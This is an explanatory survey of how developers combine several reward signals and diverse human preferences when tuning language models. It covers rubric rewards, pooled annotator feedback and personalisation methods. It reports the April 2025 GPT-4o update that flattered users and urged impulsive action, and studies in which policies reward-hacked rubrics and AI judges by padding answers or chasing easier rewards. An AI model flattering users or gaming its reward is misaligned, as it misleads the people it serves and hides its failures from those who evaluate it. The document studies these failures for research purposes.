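$$-\log\sigma\!\big(w_S^\top[f(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-f(x,y_{\text{rejected}})]\big) \;+\; \big\|W_M^\top f(x,y)-s\big\|^2.$$

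The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second is the squared error of the attribute predictions, which will be high if the shared network captures only what separates chosen from rejected answers.

To test the reward model on unfamiliar requests and preferences, the team took requests from another collection, Unified-Feedback, and used a gold model with 7 billion parameters trained on that collection's preferences. The policy and the reward models had 2 billion parameters. The team used best-of-n with up to 405 samples and, separately, reinforcement learning on 20,000 requests.

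Two earlier methods each failed one of the tests. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, improved the gold reward in reinforcement learning but lowered it in best-of-n as the number of samples grew. ODIN, which separates quality from length, did the opposite. The new reward model did better than both in each test.

Zhang and colleagues also trained separate reward models on the pairwise choices and the attribute scores, then combined their outputs. This ensemble gave steady gains in reinforcement learning. But in best-of-n it did worse than the pairwise model alone, because the attribute model was weak and its scores distorted the average. The jointly trained model did not have this problem. Its overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the predicted attributes, so most of the benefit came from training the shared network rather than from combining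 scores afterwards.

This result is direct evidence that a second kind of judgement can make tuning more robust on unfamiliar requests. Some of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than its variety, because the joint model learned from more judgements than the model trained on pairwise choices alone. The gold model is also only one evaluator, and it may make some of the same errors as the reward models under test.

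The team supports the result with a theorem, which states that the average predicted attribute score $r_m$ and the overall score $r_s$ of the same answer satisfy

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an overall score of 3 would guarantee an average attribute score of at least 1.3. With $\varepsilon = 5$, it would guarantee only −3.5. The theorem assumes that the shared network's outputs are bounded, which keeps both scores bounded too, so some large enough $\varepsilon$ always exists and the guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small. It also concerns predicted attributes, which a policy might learn to exploit as well. Finally, it assumes that the attribute scores and the pairwise choices are positively correlated overall, so it gives no reason to expect the same benefit from two sources with conflicting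 standards.

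## Can adding a reward signal make a model worse?

A new reward signal can make a policy worse if it conflicts with the signals already in use and outweighs them. OpenAI said this was probably partly why an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, failed.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's written instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a day later, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

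OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company already combined several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and that the update added another based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the model's memory of the user and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The user ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

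The company's standard evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgement the update had added to training, so it was unlikely to expose answers that pleased people without helping them.

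OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to offer volunteers early access. In its earlier post, OpenAI had said it would revise how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

The company called its explanation an early assessment. Unlike in the later goblin case, it published no audit of the individual reward signals. It also didn't report retraining the model without the user ratings. Restoring the old version removed every change at once, so the recovery doesn't show which change caused the damage. The case is good evidence that changes that look harmless separately can do harm together, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the ratings.

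### Why the easiest reward wins

Suppose a developer adds two rewards with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and that both are normally distributed over the answers the original model writes. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and their correlation is $\rho$. Tuning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then raises the average of the first reward by

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{w_1\sigma_1^2 + w_2\,\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\beta}.$$

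A reward's influence depends on how much it varies between answers as well as on its weight. Tuning makes some answers more likely than others, so the policy can most easily raise a reward that already differs widely between them.

For example, if both weights are 1, the correlation is zero and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the second reward rises nine times as much as the first. Tuning on the first reward alone up to a KL divergence of 2 raises it by 2 points. Tuning on both rewards up to the same KL divergence raises the first by only 0.63 points and the second by 5.7. If the correlation were below −1/3 instead, tuning on both would lower the first reward.

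Adding a reward can also change which answer scores highest. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a flawed business plan, and the model can write frank criticism, general advice or pure praise. The table uses numbers from an abstract example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). The combined reward weights quality at 60% and user approval at 40%.

| Answer | Original probability | Quality | User approval | Combined reward |
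|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| General advice | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Praise | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | **0.64** |

Criticism has the highest quality, but adding an approval signal gives the highest reward to praise, which is the worst answer. The harm depends on how strongly the developer optimises the combined reward.

| $\beta$ | Probability of praise | Average quality, both rewards | Average quality, quality reward only |
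|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 2% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 | 0.90 |

With moderate optimisation, the combined reward improves the policy, mainly by making criticism more likely than general advice. A developer who checked the policy at $\beta = 0.05$ would see a clear gain and no sign of a problem. Further optimisation makes the policy much worse than it was before tuning, even though one of the two rewards measures quality perfectly.

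### Stopping each reward at its limit

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small early language model. The model wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording of the model's line matched the real next line, and the other measured whether both lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold reward averaged other automatic measures of wording and variety.

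When the team optimised either reward alone, the gold reward first rose and then fell. They call the score at which the gold reward starts to fall the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the gold reward as a function of both scores. The highest point on this surface differed from the two proxy points, which the team attributes to the correlation between the rewards. A developer who finds a safe limit for each reward separately may therefore set the wrong limits for the combination.

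The most successful version of their method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original while holding each average reward $v_i$ at a target $\theta_i$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\xi}\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \xi_i\,(v_i-\theta_i).$$

Training adjusts the weights $\xi_i$ along with the policy. A weight rises while its reward is below the target and falls once the reward is above it. A weight can become negative, which penalises the policy for raising that reward further.

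This method gave a higher gold reward than fixed weights, even though the team chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number it used to find the targets. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low limited quality, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimisation again. Targets from the fitted surface worked better than using the separate proxy points as targets.

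Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that setting the targets requires some access to the gold reward. The experiment also used only two rewards and one dataset, with no human judges.

Later papers have used constraints for other purposes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets a minimum score for each additional objective. Such a minimum can, for instance, stop training from sacrificing safety for helpfulness, but it doesn't stop the policy from over-optimising either reward.

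### Weights that fail to set priorities

Many recent recipes use GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in the Sheffield experiments. It samples a group of answers to each request, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Developers with several rewards usually add them up first. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this loses information. Suppose a group has two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for having the right format. If one answer earns nothing, the other gets a training signal of 0.71 whether it earns one point or both.

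One method normalises each reward separately before adding them, so an answer that earns both points gets a signal of 1.41. Across five runs training a small Qwen model to use software tools, this method typically reached higher scores than GRPO for both correctness and format. In mathematics training with a length limit, it raised accuracy on competition problems by up to 6.3%. With GRPO, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps.

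Separate normalisation puts rewards on the same scale, but one may still be much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues found that a model often concentrated on the easier reward whatever the weights were. They recommend counting the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. In the business-plan example, if approval counts only for answers with a quality of at least 0.8, criticism keeps its combined reward of 0.62, while praise drops from 0.64 to 0.24. The rule needs a reliable measure of quality, because a policy that exploits flaws in that measure receives both rewards.

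Each reward's influence can also change during training. *SAW* (2026) describes a tool-use run with equal weights in which the correctness reward levelled off early and soon hardly varied between answers, while the format reward continued to vary. A reward can't affect the choice between answers that it scores equally, so format came to matter more than correctness despite the equal weights. In GRPO, correlated rewards with large scales can also dominate the normalisation and leave smaller ones with little influence, according to *CorrGRPO* (2026).

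### Many criteria that push the same way

A rubric splits the overall judgement of an answer into a list of criteria written for each request, such as naming a particular symptom. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A dozen criteria might seem harder to exploit than one overall score.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested this by training Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rrubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to requests from a separate benchmark. With the 8-billion-parameter model and medical rubrics, the score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined.

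To fix this, the team leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model. The later score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, later | Science, peak | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
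| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, Claude's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and by 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. The peaks are close together, so a developer who can regularly check the model with a stronger judge might gain as much by stopping training early. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers did worse than the ordinary rubric.

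Rubrics often contain several versions of the same criterion. If three criteria cover clear structure and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by leaving out similar criteria together.

A more accurate judge helps, but it can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Three frontier models then checked the criteria that the judge had newly counted as met. With GPT-4o mini and medical rubrics, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%.

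The three frontier models also compared answers from the tuned medical model with answers from the original. They chose the model tuned with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of requests when given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the tuned model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

A likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including particular content, while less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for avoiding unwanted content. Most of the criteria therefore encouraged the policy to write more. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained each version only once. The frontier models used as judges may also penalise length more than a patient or doctor would. Still, the same judges reversed their verdict when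 the rubric was removed, so mistakes in applying it can't be the main problem.

### Tastes that judges pass on

Preference sources can share a bias. Olmo 3's two kinds of judgement, for example, both favoured longer answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that policies exploit such biases because adding words or polite phrases is easier than reasoning better. They also point out that an AI judge passes on its own blind spots.

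AI judges can also favour models trained on their own outputs or those of related models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 requests. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, the students, to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

The team's leakage score measures how much better each student does when judged by its own teacher than by the other student's teacher. For example, if each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other teacher, the score is 20%. With Mistral students, the average score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero doesn't prove that two judges are fair, because they may have the same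 biases.

The bias was weaker when the judge and the teacher were less closely related. The table gives results for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation of the judge to the teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students learned by imitation. When GPT-4o and Gemini instead chose between existing answers and the team trained the students on those choices with DPO, the score was only 5.2%. A test that only put examples in the student's instructions gave −2.7%, so a difference of a few points may be noise. Preference tuning with an AI judge may therefore pass on the judge's preferences much more weakly than copying its answers does.

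Li and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's answers with human-written text or answers from many models, keeping the total at 30,000. The leakage score fell roughly in line with the teacher's share, but they found no share low enough to count as safe. In a later test, rewriting the students' answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the bias concerned style.

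### Are the weights to blame?

A defender of using several preference sources can argue that all these failures come from poor selection and weighting, not from variety. With perfectly chosen weights, adding a signal could never make the model worse, because giving it a weight of zero restores the old reward. In the business-plan example, the critical answer again gets the higher reward if approval has a weight of 35% instead of 40%. OpenAI still says user ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

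*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also proposes constructing the reward signal better. It uses exact checks where possible, shows the judge only the information needed for each criterion, and normalises the rewards separately before combining them. Learned data weights made Gemini's judgements a useful addition to human votes on chatbot answers, which also supports improving how signals are combined.

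But choosing good weights requires a separate measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues needed a gold reward to set their targets, and learning the data weights required trusted judgements. None of OpenAI's many evaluations showed clearly enough that the balance was wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. Without a test for flattery, a developer may do better to leave thumbs-up data out than to guess its weight.

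## Does feedback from many people stop a model from serving one taste?

Asking more people gives a developer a better estimate of the split in opinion but doesn't change the split. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. With 100 annotators, the measured share will typically be about 5 points off, and with 10,000, about half a point off. Either way, A's pooled reward is about $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than B's. As with the 70:30 split over the sky answers, tuning exaggerates the majority's preference. If the starting model writes each answer half the time, tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ makes it write A about 98% of the time.

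With $\beta = 1$ the model would write A 60% of the time, in proportion to the votes, but that isn't clearly fairer. On average, users would get the answer they prefer 52% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$), compared with 60% if the model always wrote A. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* makes the same point with a 51 to 49 split, where always giving the more popular answer fails 49% of users every time, while sampling in proportion fails every user about half the time. To do better, the model needs information about who is asking, or a third answer that both groups like.

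### What a pooled reward leaves out

The pooled share also doesn't show where a split comes from. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model with enough data learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the judgements. If two thirds of the judgements come from people who choose A 80% of the time, and one third from people who choose it 20% of the time, the average is 60%. A population in which everyone chooses A 60% of the time produces the same reward.

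With more than two answers, pooled training doesn't always rank the majority's favourite first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it ranks answers by Borda count, a score from voting theory that here means the average probability that a person prefers an answer to another one. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common.

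Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins and its Bradley-Terry score, with A's score set to zero.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score although most annotators prefer A. If the starting model writes all three equally often, tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ makes it write B about 95% of the time. B is a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But A would win if C were missing from the data, so the result depends on which other answers annotators compare.

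Annotators can also help their favourite win by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's count drops to 40% and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known this weakness of the Borda count, and that it gives annotators a reason to misreport.

Choices also don't show how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose including the information makes an answer one point less useful to 80% of users and twenty points more useful to the other 20%. Average usefulness rises by 3.2 points, but users prefer the answer without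 the information in four out of five comparisons, so the answer with it gets a pooled reward 1.39 lower.

The team proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Ratings of usefulness could help the low-income students in this example, but they would also give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which the team warns could be dangerous.

### Protecting the group that does worst

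Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a group loses out when a developer tunes the policy on the pooled reward instead of the group's own. Leaving out constants that depend on the model, the loss is at least proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)}{\beta^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the judgements and $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. Reducing a group's share from 40% to 10% raises this bound by half. The theorem covers a reward that ignores which group a user belongs to, so it doesn't rule out a single model that adapts to whoever is asking.

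Their alternative starts with a fixed number of reward models. The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. It then tunes one policy for the group with the lowest average reward:

$$\max_\pi \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the 60:40 example, suppose each group gives its preferred answer one point and the other answer none. If the policy writes A with probability $p$, the groups' average scores are $p$ and $1-p$, and the lower score is highest at $p = 0.5$. This would hold even if the second group made up only 1% of users. *MPO* (2025) describes the objective as a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the sum as small as possible. A group's size therefore does not affect its weight.

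The method works better when a compromise exists. If a third answer is worth 0.7 points to both groups, a model that always writes it gives each group 0.7 points instead of 0.5. However, the objective has the same weakness as taking the minimum of several reward models' scores. An arbitrary constant in one group's scores could stop the method from ever treating that group as the worst off.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the judgements favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. A policy tuned on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

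A larger experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 imitated annotators with different tastes. The table covers one pair of annotator groups. Accuracy is how often the pooled reward model predicted a group's choices, and the win rate is how often the tuned policy beat the original by that group's standards.

| Training | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
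|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At a 10:1 ratio, tuning made the policy worse for the smaller group. The same happened with the two other pairs of groups, where the smaller group's win rates were 45% and 46%.

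MaxMin-RLHF's advantage is less certain than its lead over the 10:1 policy suggests. MaxMin-RLHF trained its separate reward models on evenly divided users, so the fair comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups. Against that policy, it gained 8 points for the second group here, and only 2 and 3 points with the other two pairs. Each test used 50 requests, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

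The team also tested the reward models on ten new simulated users from each group. After four rounds of training, the method assigned every user to the correct group. But all of these users came from the two groups it was trained on, and it would have assigned a user with a different taste to one of those groups too.

### Learning a new user's taste from a few choices

A developer can avoid fixed groups by treating each person's taste as a different mixture of shared criteria. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* gives user $h$ the reward

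$$r_h(x,y) = w_h \cdot \phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features that all users share and $w_h$ contains that user's weights. Suppose the features are brevity and technical detail. Parents might have the weights $(1,-1)$ and physics teachers $(-1,1)$. A new user who wants short, technical answers has the weights $(1,1)$, which match neither group but need no new feature.

The model learns its features from choices labelled with anonymous annotator IDs, and nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the method keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights from that person's choices. This is an ordinary logistic regression, so it needs little data.

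The team at Google DeepMind tested the method on synthetic users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Some of these users judged the training pairs, and the team used the method to predict the choices of 500 others. With ten choices from each new user, the predictions were right about 70% of the time. The method adapted well with 30 choices, and additional choices improved it only slightly.

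Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary reward model on the same ten choices was no better than leaving it unchanged. The features therefore have to come from training that distinguishes between annotators. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the ten choices in their prompts and did no better than chance. The choices reflected a preference about adverbs that few real people would hold so consistently.

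The improvement carried over to best-of-n, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers. With up to 40 answers to pick from, new users preferred the adapted reward model's picks to the ordinary reward model's, and the adapted model's lead grew with the number of answers. The team didn't use the adapted model to tune a policy. In tests where existing reward models simulated the users, with 50 choices from each new user, the method matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases. However, the team had kept only the pairs on which at least three of the simulated users disagreed with the majority.

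The same work helps to explain when feedback from many people is useful. If $m$ annotators each judge $n$ pairs, the main term in its bound on the gap between training and test error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}.$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the model's error varies across one person's judgements, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much its average error varies between people. More judgements from the same people reduce only the part that comes from $V_{\text{within}}$. If the two variances are equal, 10,000 judgements from 10,000 people make this term about seven times smaller than 10,000 judgements from 100 people. But a method that learns personal weights still needs several judgements from each person.

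#### Training on both sides of a conflict

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* trains one model to follow whichever of two opposed preferences is stated in its instructions. Its dataset has 4,652 items about four such conflicts, including taking or avoiding risks and wanting a reward now or later. The method, called paired fine-tuning, trains the model on two answers to each scenario, one for each preference, and minimises the sum of their losses. The model learns to imitate these answers without comparing them with rejected ones, so this isn't preference tuning in the usual sense.

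The table shows how often a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters chose an option that fitted the stated preference, after training on 1,000 examples.

| Training | One side | Opposite side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 63.5% | 55.9% |
| One side only | 85.3% | 35.3% | 60.3% |
| Opposite side only | 33.7% | 85.6% | 59.6% |
| Both sides, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 74.2% | 79.6% |
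| Both sides, paired fine-tuning | 88.3% | 81.8% | 85.1% |

Training on one side made the model much worse at following the other, a simple case of fitting to one group. Most of the improvement came from including both sides, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same two-sided data produced 24 of the 29 points. With a Llama model on a second dataset, ordinary and paired fine-tuning both scored 96.7%.

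The model infers a new user's preference from three past examples and then follows it, but the evidence for this step is weaker. The abstract gives 44.76% as the improvement in matching individual users, but the results list it as the Qwen model's accuracy on questions where it had to select every suitable option, so the figure may not measure an improvement. Training on only one of the four conflicts also didn't generalise well to the others, so a new user's taste probably has to resemble one in the training data.

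#### How much a choice between two answers reveals

A developer can also put a user's past choices into the model's input and leave its weights unchanged. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple model of this kind can fail for a new user, however many choices it is given.

Their model has a single layer, which averages the user's choices and applies a fixed linear formula learned from earlier users. But the average isn't proportional to the strength of the preference. Suppose one answer is always a unit better on some criterion, and choosing it counts as +1 while choosing the other counts as −1. A user who gives the criterion a weight $w$ then has an average choice of $\tanh(w/2)$, which is 0.46 for $w=1$ and 0.96 for $w=4$. A formula that is right for the user with $w=1$ multiplies the average by 2.16, so it gives the user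 with $w=4$ a weight of only 2.1. It then predicts that this user will choose the better answer 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%. With several criteria, the distortion can also change which answer the model predicts a user will prefer.

The proof doesn't establish the introduction's stronger claim that choices between two answers make such adaptation impossible even for expressive models. Under the same assumptions, a logistic regression on enough varied choices would recover the user's weights, and the reward-feature method adapts in this way.

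Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose, because people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. In their model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the strength of the preference. They tested this with GPT-2 on synthetic users and on 42 people's choices between pairs of foods. In the food test, the language model received 16 earlier choices.

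| Test | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, familiar kind of user | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Synthetic, new kind of user | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food, familiar kind of user | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food, new kind of user | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In the food test, accuracy for new kinds of user with only four earlier choices was 58.1% without response times and 60.5% with them. The drop for new synthetic users suggests that the problem isn't limited to one-layer models. But choosing between snacks is much quicker than comparing two long answers, where the time also depends on how much there is to read. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

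### Different people, similar answers

All these methods need annotators' choices to reveal how tastes differ, and recruiting a varied group doesn't guarantee that. For PRISM (2024), an early attempt to collect such data, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited a demographically balanced group, focused on conversations about values and offered answers from 21 language models. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) call PRISM the most diverse open preference dataset before their own, but find that its answers are too alike.

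One example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the models write only secular replies, annotators of every background can choose only between those, and the dataset can't show that some of them wanted a religious one.

To measure the problem, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and, for each one, chose among a standard answer from a Llama model and three answers that the team had selected to express different values. The team analysed two contrasts from the World Values Survey. The first is between secular and traditional values, and the second is between self-expression and survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security.

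People's choices varied widely within every country. The team then had 21 current models answer the same requests in English. Nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, where they matched only 41% of the human scores. The exact share is uncertain because a GPT-4o judge classified the models' answers, and it had been right 80% to 91% of the time on the selected answers. Raising the randomness of the models' word choices didn't reliably widen their range of values.

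Preference datasets typically offer an annotator at most four answers. When the team sampled four answers independently from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. The team then asked for all four answers at once and specified that they should represent diverse values. This raised the figure for traditional answers to 60% and the figure for survival values to 53%, even though the instruction didn't name any of the values.

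The difference also affected the tuned policies. The team tried to steer models towards each of the four values using instructions, imitation, DPO and GRPO. All four methods worked poorly with PRISM's original answers and better with answers from the new procedure. Asking one model for diverse answers gave better training data than sampling 21 models separately. Using more models is therefore a poor substitute for checking that the answers differ in ways people care about. But these experiments steered models towards one known value at a time, so they don't show that a single policy can serve all the people surveyed.

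The team used this procedure to collect Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, and 44% of the judgements include a written explanation.

### Do current reward models notice what a user asks for?

A reward model can't serve different tastes if it ignores them even when users state them. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models follow stated preferences, using a benchmark of 1,097 items. Each item has four answers to the same question, written by language models in clearly different styles, and four requests, each best met by a different answer. For a question about armed robbery, one request is for a precise legal definition, which suits a short, formal answer. Another is for an explanation aimed at teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits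 a long, casual one. Every request also comes in two rephrased versions.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including language models acting as judges and models that used the scores implied by DPO. The table shows four of them. Random guessing would score 50% on pairs and 25% on choosing the best of four answers.

| Reward model | Right on pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 version | 70.0% | 49.2% |
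| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Tulu 3 reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu 3, scores implied by DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |

The model in the first row was the most accurate of all 24 on pairs, and its best-of-four score was just below the top score of 49.3%. But with four answers to choose from, it still chose a wrong one about half the time, even though the request said what the user wanted. It did worst on reasoning, where it picked the right answer for 42% of requests.

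Skywork AI checked the training pairs for these models against a single standard. The newer Llama version scored 12 to 28 points higher than an earlier one on six of Skywork's seven benchmarks, but only 3.3 points higher on *RMGAP*'s pairs. The models got better at judging general quality, but this evidently did little to make them more responsive to different wishes.

Some of the errors may come from the benchmark. Language models wrote the answers and the requests, and people checked only a random 20% of the items, so other readers might disagree about which style suits a request. The benchmark also covers only preferences that the user states, so a reward model that did well on it might still fail to infer a taste from a user's past choices.

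### Which disagreements are worth keeping?

Annotators misread requests, lose concentration and overlook false claims. A model that treats these mistakes as personal tastes will serve people worse than one that ignores the mistakes.

Pooling deals well with errors that are equally likely for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's deviations from the average value of an answer are independent and follow the same distribution for all answers, pooled training normally ranks the answers correctly. Suppose everyone would be better served by A, but each person chooses it only 60% of the time because the two answers are hard to tell apart. It is then appropriate for the model to write A 98% of the time. But if annotators miss false claims because they are written in a confident style, for instance, the errors all favour confident answers, and adding more annotators won't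 remove them.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* shows in theory that if users agree, a model that distinguishes between them may need more examples to reach the same accuracy as one that doesn't. Adapting to a single person can also overfit to errors in their labels. If a user makes a mistake in 20% of choices, ten choices contain two mistakes on average, and weights that fit all ten have learned the mistakes too.

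Developers can often tell errors from differences in taste by asking the same people again. Suppose 60% of judgements favour A. If everyone chooses A with 60% probability, two judgements of the same pair agree 52% of the time, whether they come from one person or two. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, two different people still agree 52% of the time, but each person always agrees with their own earlier choice. A real taste should also help predict the same person's choices on other pairs. Both tests need data that records who made each judgement, which a pooled list of pairs leaves out.

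A reward model can also estimate how much judgements of an answer vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On Anthropic's data, differences between answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in helpfulness judgements and 77% in harmlessness judgements. For the two combined, they explained only 53%, because the reward model had no information about which standard the annotator had applied. A low percentage shows that something is missing from the data, but it could be taste, the annotators' instructions or carelessness.

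The same estimate can make a reward model more cautious. When the team used the low end of each range as the score, the share of harmful answers preferred to safe ones fell from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This is useful when the low scores come from people judging harm, but it would also penalise information about the Pell Grant, which most users in the admissions example don't want but a few badly need.

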